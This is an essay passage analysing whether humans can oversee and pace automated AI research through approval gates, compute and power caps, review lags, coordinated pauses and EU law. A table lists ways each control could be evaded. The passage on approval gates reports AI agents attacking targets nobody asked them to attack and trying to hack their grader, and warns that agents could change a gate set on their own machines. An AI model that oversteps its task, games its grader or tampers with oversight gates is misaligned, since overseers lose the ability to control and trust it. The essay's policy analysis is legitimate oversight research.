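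The threat of an audit might also slow research, because people would have to spend time understanding work they now approve quickly. The slowdown would help oversight, but it would also give companies a reason to resist audits.

### Too much to read

The volume of work seems to be the main limit on human review at present. Code waits for reviewers at Anthropic, and the company says its staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. OpenAI's researchers say they have AI do the reading because there is too much of it. Speed causes less trouble, since people can usually leave finished work until they have time to read it, and they could keep up with progress at twice the old pace by meeting more often.

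There is less evidence that the work is beyond people's understanding. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand and build on it. But one Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". The employee would probably have understood each step with enough time, but had not followed the steps as they happened. If people often lose track in this way, having too much work to follow will cause the same failures as having work that is too difficult to understand.

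People at the leading companies no longer keep up with everything their AIs do. If the strict form of the Tracking premise were true, their oversight would already be inadequate. The companies are in effect assuming that it is false, and that automatic review, tests and attention to exceptions are enough. They may be right about most ordinary code, where mistakes show up quickly and engineers can reverse them. They have not published the defect data that would show whether they are right about work that shapes the next model.

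## Making the system wait: approval gates, compute caps and pauses

A company that can't read everything its AIs produce could still refuse to use a new model until people have finished examining it. An overseer a thousand times slower than the system keeps full authority if the system can't continue without permission. The Pacing premise is that people can't or won't make the system wait.

In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western experts, agreed that an AI should copy or improve itself only with "explicit human approval and assistance". Bodkin and colleagues quote the statement and add that approval means nothing unless the approver understands the work.

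### What people can hold back

Every way of making an AI wait depends on something physical that people control:

| Means | What people control | A way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | The new model's weights and permission to run them | Approve without checking |
| Cap on capabilities research | The share of chips doing that research | Label the research as safety work |
| Lag before a model may do AI research | The date from which it may start | Disguise research as ordinary use |
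| Power cap | The electricity supply to a site | Get more computing from each watt |
| Verified pause | All chips that aren't serving customers | Prepare training data in advance |

An approval gate comes after a model is trained and before it is put to work. While the model awaits approval, people can keep its weights on machines that the company's research agents can't reach. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded them. Such agents might change a gate that was only a setting on the computers where they worked.

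Amodei's proposals include capability checkpoints, which trigger a stop based on what a model can do rather than on a date. Someone has to define the capability, and an AI researcher quoted by Bodkin and colleagues warned that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

An approval gate also needs enough reviewers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposal for CAISI, a US government body, to test every frontier model before release. Under the proposal, CAISI couldn't block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the tests overran a deadline. An understaffed agency would in effect approve any model it didn't finish testing in time.

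Compute caps restrict what companies do with their chips. In AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Eli Lifland and colleagues suggest that companies spend at least 70% of their computing on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. Because an inspector would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company that used this share for capabilities research would then bear the full cost of work that also benefits its rivals.

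AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, so reducing the share of compute used for capabilities research from, say, 50% to 5% would leave a tenth as much for both. But a percentage cap allows more compute as the company adds chips. With ten times as many chips, 5% would be as much compute as 50% was before.

A power cap is cruder but easier to check, because an inspector can read an electricity meter without knowing what the chips are doing. The cap slows customers' work as much as research, and better software can still do more with the same power.

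Raising the share of compute for outside customers to 100% amounts to a pause. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could require this now with almost no preparation. But companies might generate training data beforehand for later use, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

Lifland and colleagues would eventually prefer to limit risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing a permanent loss of human control or human extinction, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, 1% a month. If three companies ran at that limit for 18 months, and their risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

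1 − 0.99<sup>54</sup> = 42%.

They acknowledge that this is an enormous risk by aviation standards. They also expect companies to press the assessors for low estimates, which is harder to do with a count of chips.

### What a three-week review costs

Suppose a company takes two months to make each model generation, then stops work on the next one for three weeks while people review the result. Two months is about 61 days, so the share of calendar time it loses is

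21 ÷ (61 + 21) = 26%.

If the company could make a generation in a week, the same review would take up

21 ÷ (7 + 21) = 75%.

| Time to make a generation | Generations a year, no review | Generations a year, three-week review | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 6 | 4.5 | 26% |
| Three weeks | 17 | 8.7 | 50% |
| One week | 52 | 13 | 75% |
| One day | 365 | 17 | 95% |

Once a generation takes less time to make than to review, most of the time between generations is spent waiting for review. Making the AI faster then achieves very little. Even if it could produce a successor instantly, the company would get only about 17 generations a year, because each one would still have to be reviewed.

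The speed of AI doesn't prevent people from imposing a wait, but it does give companies more reason to cheat. By the same arithmetic, if each generation takes two months, a company that skips the review makes about a third more generations than a rival that keeps it. If each takes a week, it makes four times as many.

### Fourteen days or nine months

A wait slows research less if the company's older models continue the work in the meantime. Anthropic adopted this kind of lag in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) promised that the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving future models' capabilities. He called this a "first small step", and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow. According to Parekh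 (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of nine months.

Burtsev's model of self-improvement gives an idea of how much these waits differ. In that model, a small lead can grow at most *R*-fold in each cycle of research, and a lag sets a minimum length for the cycle. If *R* is 1.5, a lag of *D* days limits growth over a year to 1.5<sup>365/*D*</sup>:

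| Lag | Most that a small lead could grow in a year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 39,000 times |
| 60 days | 12 times |
| 90 days | 5 times |
| 9 months | 1.7 times |

These figures are upper limits, and actual progress could be slower. Training and experiments take time anyway, so a 14-day lag probably wouldn't limit the speed of self-improvement. A nine-month lag would limit it even if AI could do everything else instantly. The AI Futures Project points out that such a rule has the most effect when AI is improving fastest, so people who doubt a fast take-off should expect the rule to cause little delay. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

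In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He optimistically assumes six more generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off, and the waits for these would total only 12 weeks. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but he revised the lower speed to 85 after reading about the 14 days.

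This criticism of the lag as a way to slow development is fair, but the lag gives reviewers two weeks to test a finished model before that model starts work on its successor.

### The record of trading halts

Stock exchanges have had rules for making traders wait since 1988, the year after US share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day. Under the current US rules, a fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 index normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020. On the worst of those days, the index kept falling after the halt and closed 12% down, but it never reached the 13% threshold.

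A much shorter halt may have helped end the flash crash of 2010. Software at the futures exchange stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. Nobody could have worked out what was happening in that time, so the halt probably helped by interrupting the trading programs' reactions to one another.

Halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Many observers thought traders rushed to sell before the market could shut. On the rule's fourth day, trading lasted less than half an hour, and the regulator withdrew the rule that evening. AI developers who saw a checkpoint coming might similarly rush to finish a training run before reaching it.

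A market-wide trading halt in the United States works because it applies to every stock exchange, so nobody can gain by trading on another one. AI companies train models on their own chips and have no shared exchange that could halt them all, so someone would have to check separately that each company had paused.

### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in education, employment and justice. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' abilities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system.

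These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most such systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has delayed the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares political institutions facing AI to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello.

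Even when Article 14 applies, it won't by itself require a company to review a model before using it to build the next one, because AI research isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. In a Hoover Institution paper, Koonin distinguishes rules on how people use AI, which he considers workable, from rules on developing more capable systems. Article 14 is the first kind. Gardhouse and colleagues say the Act is based on the assumption that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release, which fits agents poorly. That assumption would fit a system that keeps replacing itself even less well.

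*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and raises a more basic objection, that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies expect. Such policies can then give false assurance, because an agency can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

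His criticism applies to approval gates too. If a law requires a signature, reviewers will sign whether or not anyone has understood the model. Their approval could instead count only if the company has first shown that they catch deliberately planted faults.

### Promises under competition

Most existing commitments are voluntary. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published policies, which can include thresholds for automated AI research. A company can change a threshold it set for itself, and has a reason to do so if a competitor is about to overtake it.

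*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that AI developers pause together, so that none falls behind the others if all comply. When a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses some of its research, and the other developers, once notified, pause related work. They resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place.

Some leaders of AI research have asked for similar measures. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a paper from September 2026, warns that people may have "little to no oversight" of automated AI research. Its authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and Dawn Song, whom Eastmoney's *AI研发自动化或引发"智能爆炸"！20多名顶尖研究人员呼吁政府加强监管* (2026) identifies as a vice-president of AI research at Meta. The summary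 on GovAI's page lists the paper's recommendations, including a speed limit on capabilities, the option to shut down high-stakes experiments, and tools for verifying international agreements. *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reports their concern that governments could act too late.

Anthropic had called in June for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. But Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders with much the same access as employees who can check whether a company keeps its promises. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors work alongside bank staff. Limits agreed between several companies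 may need government support, because competition law can forbid rivals from jointly restricting output.

The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it wants the law to require may show how much competition matters, since a company that waits loses ground unless its rivals must wait too. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors didn't seem alarmed, but one morning's trading is weak evidence about the cost of longer waits.

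A national rule leaves the same problem between countries. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely. If each three-week review used up three weeks of that lead, 17 reviews would exhaust it. That would take almost four years if each generation took two months to develop, but only about 16 months if each took a week. Lifland and colleagues would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, so their domestic plan provides limited extra time unless China joins in.

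### Whether the companies want people involved

*Losing control of AI is actually the plan* (Piper, 2026) argues that the leading companies are deliberately moving towards less human oversight. OpenAI aims to create an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months. Piper expects people to end up reading AI-written reports about research they can't follow, with new reports arriving before they finish the old ones. She argues that people won't have enough attention to watch so many agents.

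The companies don't deny that they want to automate their research. OpenAI says the resulting models will benefit people. Amodei agrees with Piper that unchecked self-improvement could become too fast for humans to control, and he proposes legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace development, and that both companies have committed to giving outside auditors access.

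Piper is right that people will follow a shrinking share of the work, but that makes oversight inadequate only if tests, proof checkers and trustworthy AI reviewers can't cover the rest. Her argument about timing is stronger, because the companies have published goals for automating research but have not shown that oversight will be ready when they reach them, and a two-week wait doesn't change that.

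Nothing in physics forces a company to run a new model on the day it finishes training. For any system that can't get past the locks on its weights and chips, the Pacing premise is false as a claim about what people can do, though it may well be true as a claim about what they will do. A company is much more likely to wait if it can verify that its rivals are waiting too, and so far companies have promised much shorter waits than they want the law to impose on everyone.
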